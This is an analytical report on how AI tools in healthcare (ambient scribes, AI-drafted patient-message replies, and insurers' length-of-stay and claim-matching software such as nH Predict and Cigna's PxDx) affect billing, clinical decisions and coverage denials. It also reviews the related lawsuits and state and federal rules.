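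But suppose the tired woman's doctor says she "may well be anemic", and the software suggests the code for anemia. The doctor accepts it before the blood count comes back normal, and nobody removes it. Six months later a colleague sees anemia in her record, assumes it explains her tiredness, and does not test her thyroid, so a series of paperwork steps has changed her treatment.

Scribes can also carry such an error into later notes. At the network Aslim and colleagues studied, Abridge drew on earlier notes and existing diagnoses when it drafted a new note. A code that one doctor accepted in a hurry could therefore appear in the next doctor's draft, where it would look like part of the patient's history.

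Missing codes can matter too. If doctors with AI scribes do record fewer depression diagnoses, the next clinician may not know to ask about the patient's mood. Castro and colleagues found a strong link between earlier codes and later interventions, which is consistent with this. But depression often recurs, so the illness itself probably explains most of the link, and their study did not test whether a code affects what later doctors do.

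### Better capture or upcoding?

Hospitals and scribe companies say higher bills mostly correct a history of underbilling. According to Advisory Board, Bobby DuPre, a chief medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health, has said that exhausted doctors often write the bare minimum for a level 3 visit when they may have done the work of a level 4 or 5. On this account, the note now supports the higher level because the scribe records the whole conversation. Aslim and colleagues agree that the extra complexity reflects "care that was actually delivered", but they did not check the bills against the visits.

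Insurers suspect upcoding, or billing for more complex care than the patient received, and can point to diagnoses that appear without the matching treatment. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reported that extra diagnoses of anemia after blood loss added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year. In the hospitals where these diagnoses rose most, transfusions did not increase significantly, according to Digital Health Insights.

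But mild anemia often needs only iron tablets, so the lack of extra transfusions does not prove the diagnoses were wrong. The analysis also covers hospital coding software, not scribes, and links the rise to AI mainly because the two happened at about the same time.

The steady rate of rejected claims that UCSF found shows that notes were consistent with billing codes, but not that the visits were as complex as billed. Insurers usually check whether the note supports the code, and AI scribes are good at writing thorough notes.

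Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. That is probably right about deliberate fraud, but if several hospitals bought software that suggests the highest code a note can support, their bills would rise together without a conspiracy. Neither Trilliant nor the Blue Cross companies are neutral, because Trilliant's customers are mostly hospitals and the Blue Cross companies pay the bills.

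Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, conceded in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there is no hard evidence either way. She added that a $100 visit may now cost $130 for the same treatment. If so, the extra code is an administrative change that raises costs, and it affects care only when it puts a misleading diagnosis in the record.

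Trilliant proposes audits, since scribes leave a record of each conversation that an insurer could compare with the bill. The idea is sensible but depends on how long the recordings are kept. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, Abridge kept audio and transcripts for 30 days. An insurer that questioned a claim two months later would have only the note, which the software wrote. Short retention is good for patients' privacy, so hospitals would have to weigh privacy against the ability to audit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also considers the accuracy of these tools hard to verify and their overall effect on spending uncertain.

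### How insurers have responded

Insurers and health systems now largely agree that coding intensity has risen, but they disagree about whether the higher bills are justified. Advisory Board quotes Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, health plans and providers had all privately accepted that scribes increase coding intensity.

On October 1, 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. Aetna Better Health has similar reviews. Many insurers look for clinicians who bill level 4 and 5 visits unusually often, and paying one level lower saves them about $50 per visit, Advisory Board reports. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls the accusations of upcoding unsubstantiated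 and objects that hospitals must file burdensome appeals to be paid for care that patients needed.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association attributes about $942 million in spending over two years to AI-assisted billing and sees no matching rise in treatment. The billing companies reply that their tools correct years of underdocumentation. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes that may help settle the dispute.

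Automatic reductions also affect doctors who coded accurately, including those who have never used a scribe. Because Cigna pays the full amount when the documentation is clear, its policy gives practices another reason to buy software that writes fuller notes. Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, expects sophisticated health systems to gain an advantage and says these tools are not reaching solo primary care doctors in underserved neighborhoods.

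## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

An AI-drafted reply goes to the patient, who may act on it the same day, whereas an AI scribe's note goes mostly to clinicians, coders and insurers. Patients write to their clinicians through a portal, which is a website or app connected to the EHR. When a message arrives, a language model in the EHR drafts an answer, and the clinician can edit and send it or start from a blank reply.

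Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many American health systems have since adopted the feature, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. An early version already handled messages about test results and medications as well as paperwork. It sorted each message into one of these categories or a general one, then gave the model a prompt for that category, along with the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note.

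Suppose the tired woman from the earlier consultation sends three messages while she waits for her blood count. She asks to move the test to next month, then asks for a refill of the prescription ibuprofen she now takes for her knee, and then writes that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. All three arrive in the same inbox, and the software drafts a reply to each.

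### Relief for the inbox

Hospitals adopted the feature because clinicians were struggling to keep up. Patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, and office visits also rose (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*).

AI drafts did not speed up physicians' replies in a 2024 randomized study described in UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*, although the university says they eased the mental effort of starting from scratch. Physicians in that study also spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In the other live trials from 2024 covered by the review, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts.

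Later studies report more mixed results. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of drafts and replied 6.76% faster, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital chose the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept the text but spent longer reading, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, describes faster replies but no drop in after-hours work. The article also links adoption of the tool to longer turnaround, so even the effect on speed is unclear.

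Clinicians' inboxes mix clinical and administrative messages, and editing AI drafts takes time for both. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, which found that edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message. Scheduling edits took the most time overall because there were so many of them.

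### Drafts that give more advice than doctors do

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to messages from primary care patients at a large rural health system. A language model labeled the kinds of content in each reply, and the table gives the share of replies that contained each kind.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts with minimal instructions | Drafts after extra training |
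|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment, such as explaining a test result | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |

Clinicians often replied with a question, while the models almost always replied with an assessment. Most of the models' drafts recommended treatment, which puts them on the clinical side of the line under the definition of clinical AI. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this pattern could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

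The figures in the table come from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so they may not apply to the larger models in commercial products. The last column shows that developers can train much of the excess advice out of a model. Seegmiller and colleagues did this using pairs of better and worse replies, based on the kinds of content clinicians value.

Even so, they estimate that the best models would save clinicians only about a quarter of their edits, roughly the same as using a colleague's reply as a draft. Clinicians evidently differ considerably in how they would answer the same message, which makes it harder to tell when a draft has changed a decision for the worse.

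### Do edited replies keep the draft's advice?

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine AI-drafted replies closely, in *The effect of using a large language model*. In 2023 they used GPT-4 to write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages as they normally would. They then received GPT-4's drafts for the same messages and edited them until they were fit to send.

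The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The mix of content in the edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from that in the drafts, and clearly different from that in the doctors' own replies. Instructions to come in were less common in the drafts than in the doctors' own replies, while education and self-care advice were more common.

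Agreement between doctors also rose, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 for the unaided replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment rather than using its wording to express their own.

The order of the experiment strengthens this reading, because each doctor had already answered the same message, which should have pulled the edited reply toward the doctor's own opinion. But a doctor can leave in a harmless paragraph about rest and fluids without changing any decision, and the study compared the overall mix of content, not the instruction each patient received. It also used fictional patients and GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

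The doctors also rated the drafts, and in 77% of the 156 ratings they thought the draft made them more efficient. In 11 ratings they thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, which is the mistake that would matter in a reply about black stools.

### Planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues tested more directly whether doctors correct errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them.

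In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of faulty drafts on average. They sent a much smaller share unedited, so some must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the doctor checked the medical content.

Four errors are a small sample, and doctors in a simulation may take less care because nobody will be hurt. But more than one in five of these drafts was faulty, and a doctor whose software is wrong once in 200 messages has much less reason to stay alert. Better models could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

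Experience seems to protect only partly against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The review adds that the fluent prose of generative models could plausibly worsen automation bias, but that the studies it found had not tested this.

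### How a draft shapes the answer

The draft reply about black stools might explain, correctly, that iron tablets and some foods can darken stools, and suggest that the woman mention it at her next visit. A doctor writing without the draft would have to ask what could cause black stools in a patient who is tired and breathless, but a doctor reviewing it may ask only whether the reply is acceptable, which is an easier test to pass.

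Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, saw this among nine eye surgeons in India, who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, a surgeon wrote one answer from scratch, could edit a GPT-4o draft for another, and revised a third by giving the software instructions. Surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon, who would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

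A draft can also leave options out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. That physician edited well, but the draft's advice about diet would not have prompted the question.

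Finally, accepting a draft is quicker than correcting it. The eye surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 50 seconds when they edited a draft. The average was 28 seconds across all the drafts they could edit directly, including those they left unchanged, which implies about 21 seconds for a draft they accepted unchanged. Nearly all of the time saved therefore came from unchanged drafts. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that long drafts would help substantially only if physicians needed to edit less than 30% of the text.

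Still, other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, against 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, and some were too brief to be safe. But these were general questions, for which one good answer suits most patients, whereas the right reply to the woman with black stools depends on her history.

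### Evidence of careful editing

Clinicians seem more careful in practice than the doctors in the experiments were. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In examples from the UC San Diego study, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts in live pilots almost always needed edits before sending.

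Part of the difference may be that doctors can ignore a bad draft at work but are expected to deal with it in an experiment. If clinicians mainly use the drafts they already agree with, the drafts will influence fewer decisions than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. However, the live studies counted edits and minutes, so they didn't measure how many errors got through. The Dutch figures are also less reassuring, because clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it, close to the share of AI-written notes that physicians left unmodified in the Abridge data.

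The *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026) reported clinicians' ratings of replies to 51 messages. Two models that a hospital managed itself scored higher than Epic's drafts, mostly for completeness and empathy. Because of occasional doubts about clinical recommendations, the paper concluded that a person must still review each reply.

Patients seem to like the drafts. Researchers at Duke asked 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee to judge replies to invented messages, some written by physicians and some drafted by AI and lightly edited. They preferred the AI-drafted replies however serious the topic, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. Anand Chowdhury of Duke called the findings "reassuring" in Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025). But satisfaction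 is a weak guide to whether the advice was right, because patients may well feel better looked after when a message is longer and kinder. In another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, patients' satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of the information.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information", unless a human reviews the message. The disclosure must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed it as existing law in August.

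Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) explains that messages about scheduling or billing fall outside the law. According to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, a clinical message is also exempt if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it.

| Patient's message | Type of reply | If nobody reviews the reply | If a licensed clinician reviews it |
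|---|---|---|---|
| Can I move my blood test to next month? | Administrative | No disclaimer | No disclaimer |
| Can I have a refill of my ibuprofen? | Depends on what the reply says | Disclaimer if it discusses her health | No disclaimer |
| My stools have turned black. | Clinical | Disclaimer and contact details | No disclaimer |

The appointment change is the easiest to classify, but it would delay a test for possible bleeding by a month. Software could legally confirm the new date without a clinician's involvement or a disclaimer. That seems acceptable for most appointments, and a receptionist might have made the same change.

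The refill question is the hardest case. "Your prescription will be ready on Thursday" reads like a clerical message, while "it is fine to keep taking it with food" is medical advice, but the first reply does just as much harm if the ibuprofen is making the patient bleed. The law classifies a message by the information in it, so it would treat the first reply as administrative even though approving the refill is a clinical decision.

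The reply about black stools is clearly clinical. If the software sent it on its own, the woman would learn that AI wrote it and how to reach a person, but she would learn neither if a doctor spent 20 seconds on the same text and pressed send. The law's exemption sets no minimum review time and requires no edits. In California, doctors who read a faulty draft in Biro and colleagues' experiment and missed the error could have sent it without a disclaimer.

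An earlier, broader version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, covered AI tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", which describes the drafting feature almost exactly. By June 2024 an amendment had limited the disclaimer to clinical information, according to *Legislative Analysis* (2024), in which the Medical Board of California supported the bill.

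There is a good case for the exemption. A doctor who reads and sends a message takes responsibility for it, as with a letter that an assistant typed. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to keep a clinician in the process, because unreviewed replies must carry the disclaimer. If every message carried a label, patients would soon stop reading it.

The Duke results weaken the case against disclosure a little, since disclosure lowered satisfaction only slightly and respondents preferred the shortest wording. A patient who knew that software wrote the first draft might be quicker to ask whether the doctor saw that she takes ibuprofen. But a disclaimer would not tell her what the reply had left out, so its benefit would probably also be modest.

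The exemption is also hard to police. The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and Morgan Lewis reported in 2024 that the boards expected to take complaints through their websites. But a patient who receives medical advice with no disclaimer cannot tell whether AI was involved, whether a clinician reviewed the advice, or whether the clinic broke the law. The clinic's message logs might show who opened the draft and for how long, but not how carefully they read it.

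## Insurers' length-of-stay predictions and claim reviews

California doesn't require its disclaimer on a message that a clinician has read. Similarly, health insurers say that when software helps them process claims, a doctor still makes every decision to refuse payment on medical grounds. A careless review can do more harm with claims than with messages, because a patient whose insurer stops paying may have to leave a nursing facility or go without treatment.

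### Claims work that rests on clinical judgment

Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. Insurers do it before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility (continued-stay review), or after the bill arrives. It requires clinical judgment, although it resembles claims administration in its use of reference numbers, deadlines and form letters. Medicare, for example, pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. For an 84-year-old recovering from a broken hip, someone has to judge whether she can manage her stairs and whether her daughter could look after her, and her own doctor weighs the same facts before sending her home.

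When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the treatment decision formally stays with the doctor and the patient, but few people can pay for months in a nursing facility themselves. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that plaintiffs claim out-of-pocket costs of up to $70,000.

Insurers have a public policy reason for these checks. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, partly to control costs, and that regulators expect its plans to reduce unnecessary care. A longer stay also isn't always better for the patient.

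### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth manages post-acute care, meaning the care that patients receive after leaving the hospital. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones, as Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry.

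UnitedHealth Group says the tool estimates how much function a patient will regain in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy that will take, how long the stay will last, how likely the patient is to return to the hospital, and how much help the patient will need from a caregiver. It also shows where similar patients went after their stays. The length-of-stay estimate is useful for administrative work. If it is 16 days, for example, staff could order a shower rail or arrange home care in the second week, so that the patient does not have to stay in the facility waiting for a rail.

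The company's care coordinators, about 2,000 staff who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's records. The company says only these physicians deny coverage, and that they do so "without relying on nH Predict".

Coordinators also use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary, although the company says that they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. These dates determine when the insurer next considers whether to stop paying, even though setting them looks like an administrative task. If one review in ten wrongly ended a patient's coverage, a patient with one review would have a 10% chance of losing coverage by mistake, and a patient with three would have a 27% chance. If a short estimate leads to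 earlier and more frequent reviews, it raises the risk of a denial even when the doctor who signs the denial has never seen the estimate. This would be an example of decision influence, the third kind of drift.

### The reported 1% target

In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported on internal documents in which UnitedHealth managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely "a guide".

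For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so nobody could meet the target for every patient, and it presumably applied to an average. If individual stays typically differ from the estimate by ten days in either direction, the average for a coordinator with 50 patients would typically be off by about a day and a half, or 7%, through chance alone. That coordinator could meet the target reliably only by steering patients toward the estimate. Across thousands of patients, chance differences would largely cancel out, and the target could be a legitimate check on the tool's accuracy. It therefore matters a great deal whether managers applied the target to individual coordinators or to the whole operation.

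The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections. The Star Tribune notes that the complaint cites STAT for this, so the complaint and STAT's reporting count as one piece of evidence. The case may yield better evidence, because a judge has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for its post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017.

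### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died brought the case in November 2023, and other patients later joined. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose Medicare Advantage benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. Potter recounts that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his care and his family then paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

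The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges similar cutoffs for other patients after about 8 to 19 days. One man, Frank Perry, lost coverage in four successive admissions. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth does not let staff deviate from the tool's recommendations, so calling them "recommendations" means little. The pattern is consistent with their theory, but it is limited evidence because anyone suing over an early cutoff will have had one. The crucial comparison is between the date each patient's coverage ended and the date nH Predict had estimated.

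Many accounts of the case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and Potter reports their estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about two reversals, with the other 998 untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the rest.

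Medicare Advantage as a whole has the same problem. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department is a better guide to the error rate, because its reviewers examined a sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that about 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but at 2023 volumes it would amount to about 400,000 wrong denials a year.

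The courts have not yet decided what the tool does. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth told customers in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that nobody could finish. At that stage the judge had to assume these allegations were true.

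According to the same ruling, UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict, but its 2026 filing describes several uses. The company may have meant only that it did not use the tool to decide coverage, which is still its position. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) denies that the tool replaced physicians.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also hand over its internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool, but not the source code or the underlying data. The judge postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage.

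According to UnitedHealth, neither side had questioned any fact witnesses under oath by August. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of the whole group, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have been pushed back, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) from September extended one deadline and required the parties to propose changes to others.

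Even if the plaintiffs win, the court will not rule on whether each patient needed more care, because the surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who makes coverage decisions. A nearly identical suit against Humana, which also used naviHealth, is under way.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system reviews bills for care that patients have already received. The news organization ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had drawn up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which the company would accept each one. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list. If they did not match, it passed the claim to a doctor to sign the denial, and the doctor could sign a batch of denials without opening a patient's file.

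If the doctor in the earlier consultation orders a test of the tired woman's iron stores, Cigna's list might accept a claim coded for suspected anemia. It might not accept one coded only for tiredness, although the patient, the test and the doctor's reasoning are the same.

ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. As Potter summarizes it, the complaint in a California class action similarly alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

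Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helps the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the review cannot deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Cigna is right about the technology, since a table of codes is enough to sort claims this way. Its point about timing is only partly convincing, because a patient who receives a surprise bill for a blood test may well refuse the next one.

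Some automatic matching is defensible. A claim for a pregnancy scan on a man with a broken wrist is almost certainly a clerical error, and reading his medical record would add nothing. But denying a claim because a test was medically unnecessary is a judgment about a patient, and 1.2 seconds is too short to make one. If ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna's doctors exercised their clinical judgment when they wrote the list, and hardly any when they later signed the denials.

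No court has settled whether this was lawful. The *Minute Order* (2026) in the California case gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to seek approval for a class action and Cigna until December 23 to oppose it.

### The Senate's findings

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, when its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times higher than in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care at roughly three times their overall denial rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

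The staff also described insurers automating their reviews during the same years. UnitedHealthcare tested an automated system that sped up reviews and raised the denial rate. Company documents attributed the increase partly to the system finding evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. A UnitedHealthcare group explored whether software could predict which denials patients would appeal. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterized its practices and ignored Medicare's demands for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

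The report did not measure how many denials any tool caused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited it as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the software and the new managers arrived together, so their effects cannot be separated in these figures. naviHealth also started work in July 2019, so the 2019 figure is not a clean baseline.

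The 22.7% figure also covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. NaviHealth does not use nH Predict in those hospitals, according to a sworn statement that the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict. The figure also concerns prior authorization requests, whereas most of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay.

Still, the figures do not rule out a role for the tool. The ninefold rise was in skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth did use it. UnitedHealth's filing says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization "since May 2023", which implies that they used it in some part before then, during the years the Senate staff examined. The company maintains that its medical directors never relied on it to deny a request.

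### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, responded first, with an April 2023 rule that has bound Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024. Plans must generally apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare and decide each case on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity.

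In February 2024, CMS explained how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision, but it may not end post-acute coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone. It must reassess the patient first. The guidance covers almost exactly the practice alleged against UnitedHealth, but it does not stop a plan from using the prediction to decide when to reassess.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It covers AI, algorithms and other software that health plans use in utilization review, so it would cover a tool like PxDx even if, as Cigna argues, PxDx is not AI. The software must consider the individual patient's clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical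 necessity. State regulators can inspect the tools.

SB 1120 probably does little for patients like Lokken, however, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. The Minnesota court dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims for this reason. The federal rule is the main protection for those patients.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, while Texas forbids automated systems from making adverse decisions even in part. In June 2025, large insurers also pledged to reduce prior authorization and to have medical professionals review every clinical denial. At the federal level, CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

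CMS also began using such software on January 1, 2026, when it launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Prior authorization has been uncommon in traditional Medicare, which made fewer than 400,000 such decisions in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage.

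Under WISeR, only a clinician can reject a request, and doctors who skip prior authorization have their claims reviewed before payment. CMS chose services with a record of fraud and overuse, where refusing payment may protect patients as well as the budget. But the companies that employ the reviewing clinicians earn a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for quality, which gives them a financial interest in refusals. Critics object to a similar incentive in Medicare Advantage.

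### Judgment or a signature

All of these rules put a human in charge of denials, which does some good. Patients have a person to hold responsible, and the insurer must use a doctor's time for every denial but not necessarily for an approval. This difference is built into the coordinators' job at naviHealth. It should lead to fewer wrong denials if each denial takes a meaningful amount of a doctor's time, but at 1.2 seconds a claim it takes almost none.

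The rules cover much less about the conditions in which the human works. According to ProPublica, a doctor signed every denial in Cigna's system. A doctor also signs UnitedHealth's denials, but the dispute there is about earlier steps, when a coordinator chooses a review date or decides that a case is doubtful enough to refer. The estimate may influence which cases are referred, and the doctor may see only those. Doctors who edited AI-drafted messages often left planted errors in place, even though no employer had set them a target.

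To exercise judgment, a doctor needs at least enough time to read the patient's record and the freedom to disagree with the software without being penalized. Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring this, but independence is hard to verify from outside. A doctor can review a case individually, reading the whole file, and still deny coverage because of a 1% target. The records on pay and discipline that the Minnesota court ordered disclosed may therefore be better evidence of who decides than the name on the denial letter.

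Removing the software would not guarantee good judgment. The inspector general's sample, which included wrongly refused payments, dates from June 2019, a month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth, though some other insurers may already have been using similar tools. The inspector general traced many of those refusals to human error, such as a reviewer overlooking a document. A well-designed program might catch some of those mistakes, and software that only approves requests carries little risk for patients. California's law forbids software to deny, delay or modify care but does not forbid it to approve care.

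## Electronic health records: what fieldwork found

A doctor who reviews an insurer's denial often knows the patient only through the record, and somebody chose what to include in it and what to leave out. If those choices are already part of treating the patient, software that makes them is doing some clinical work. The Royal College of Physicians makes this argument against leaving AI scribes unregulated. Ethnographers, who observe people at work for long periods, began studying medical records decades before AI scribes existed.

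### Paper records

In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, working with Egon Bittner, tried to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to study how it chose which applicants to treat. The files had so many gaps that they could barely answer the question. Garfinkel concluded that they were poor only as a source of statistics. Staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic, so a few words were enough, and filling in details for future readers took time from other work. The clinic mainly needed the files to show, if anyone asked, that it had dealt with a patient properly, and they did that well.

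This makes a note harder to interpret than it looks. "Tired, ?anemia, bloods" is enough for the doctor who wrote it, but a program summarizing the chart has only those words to go on.

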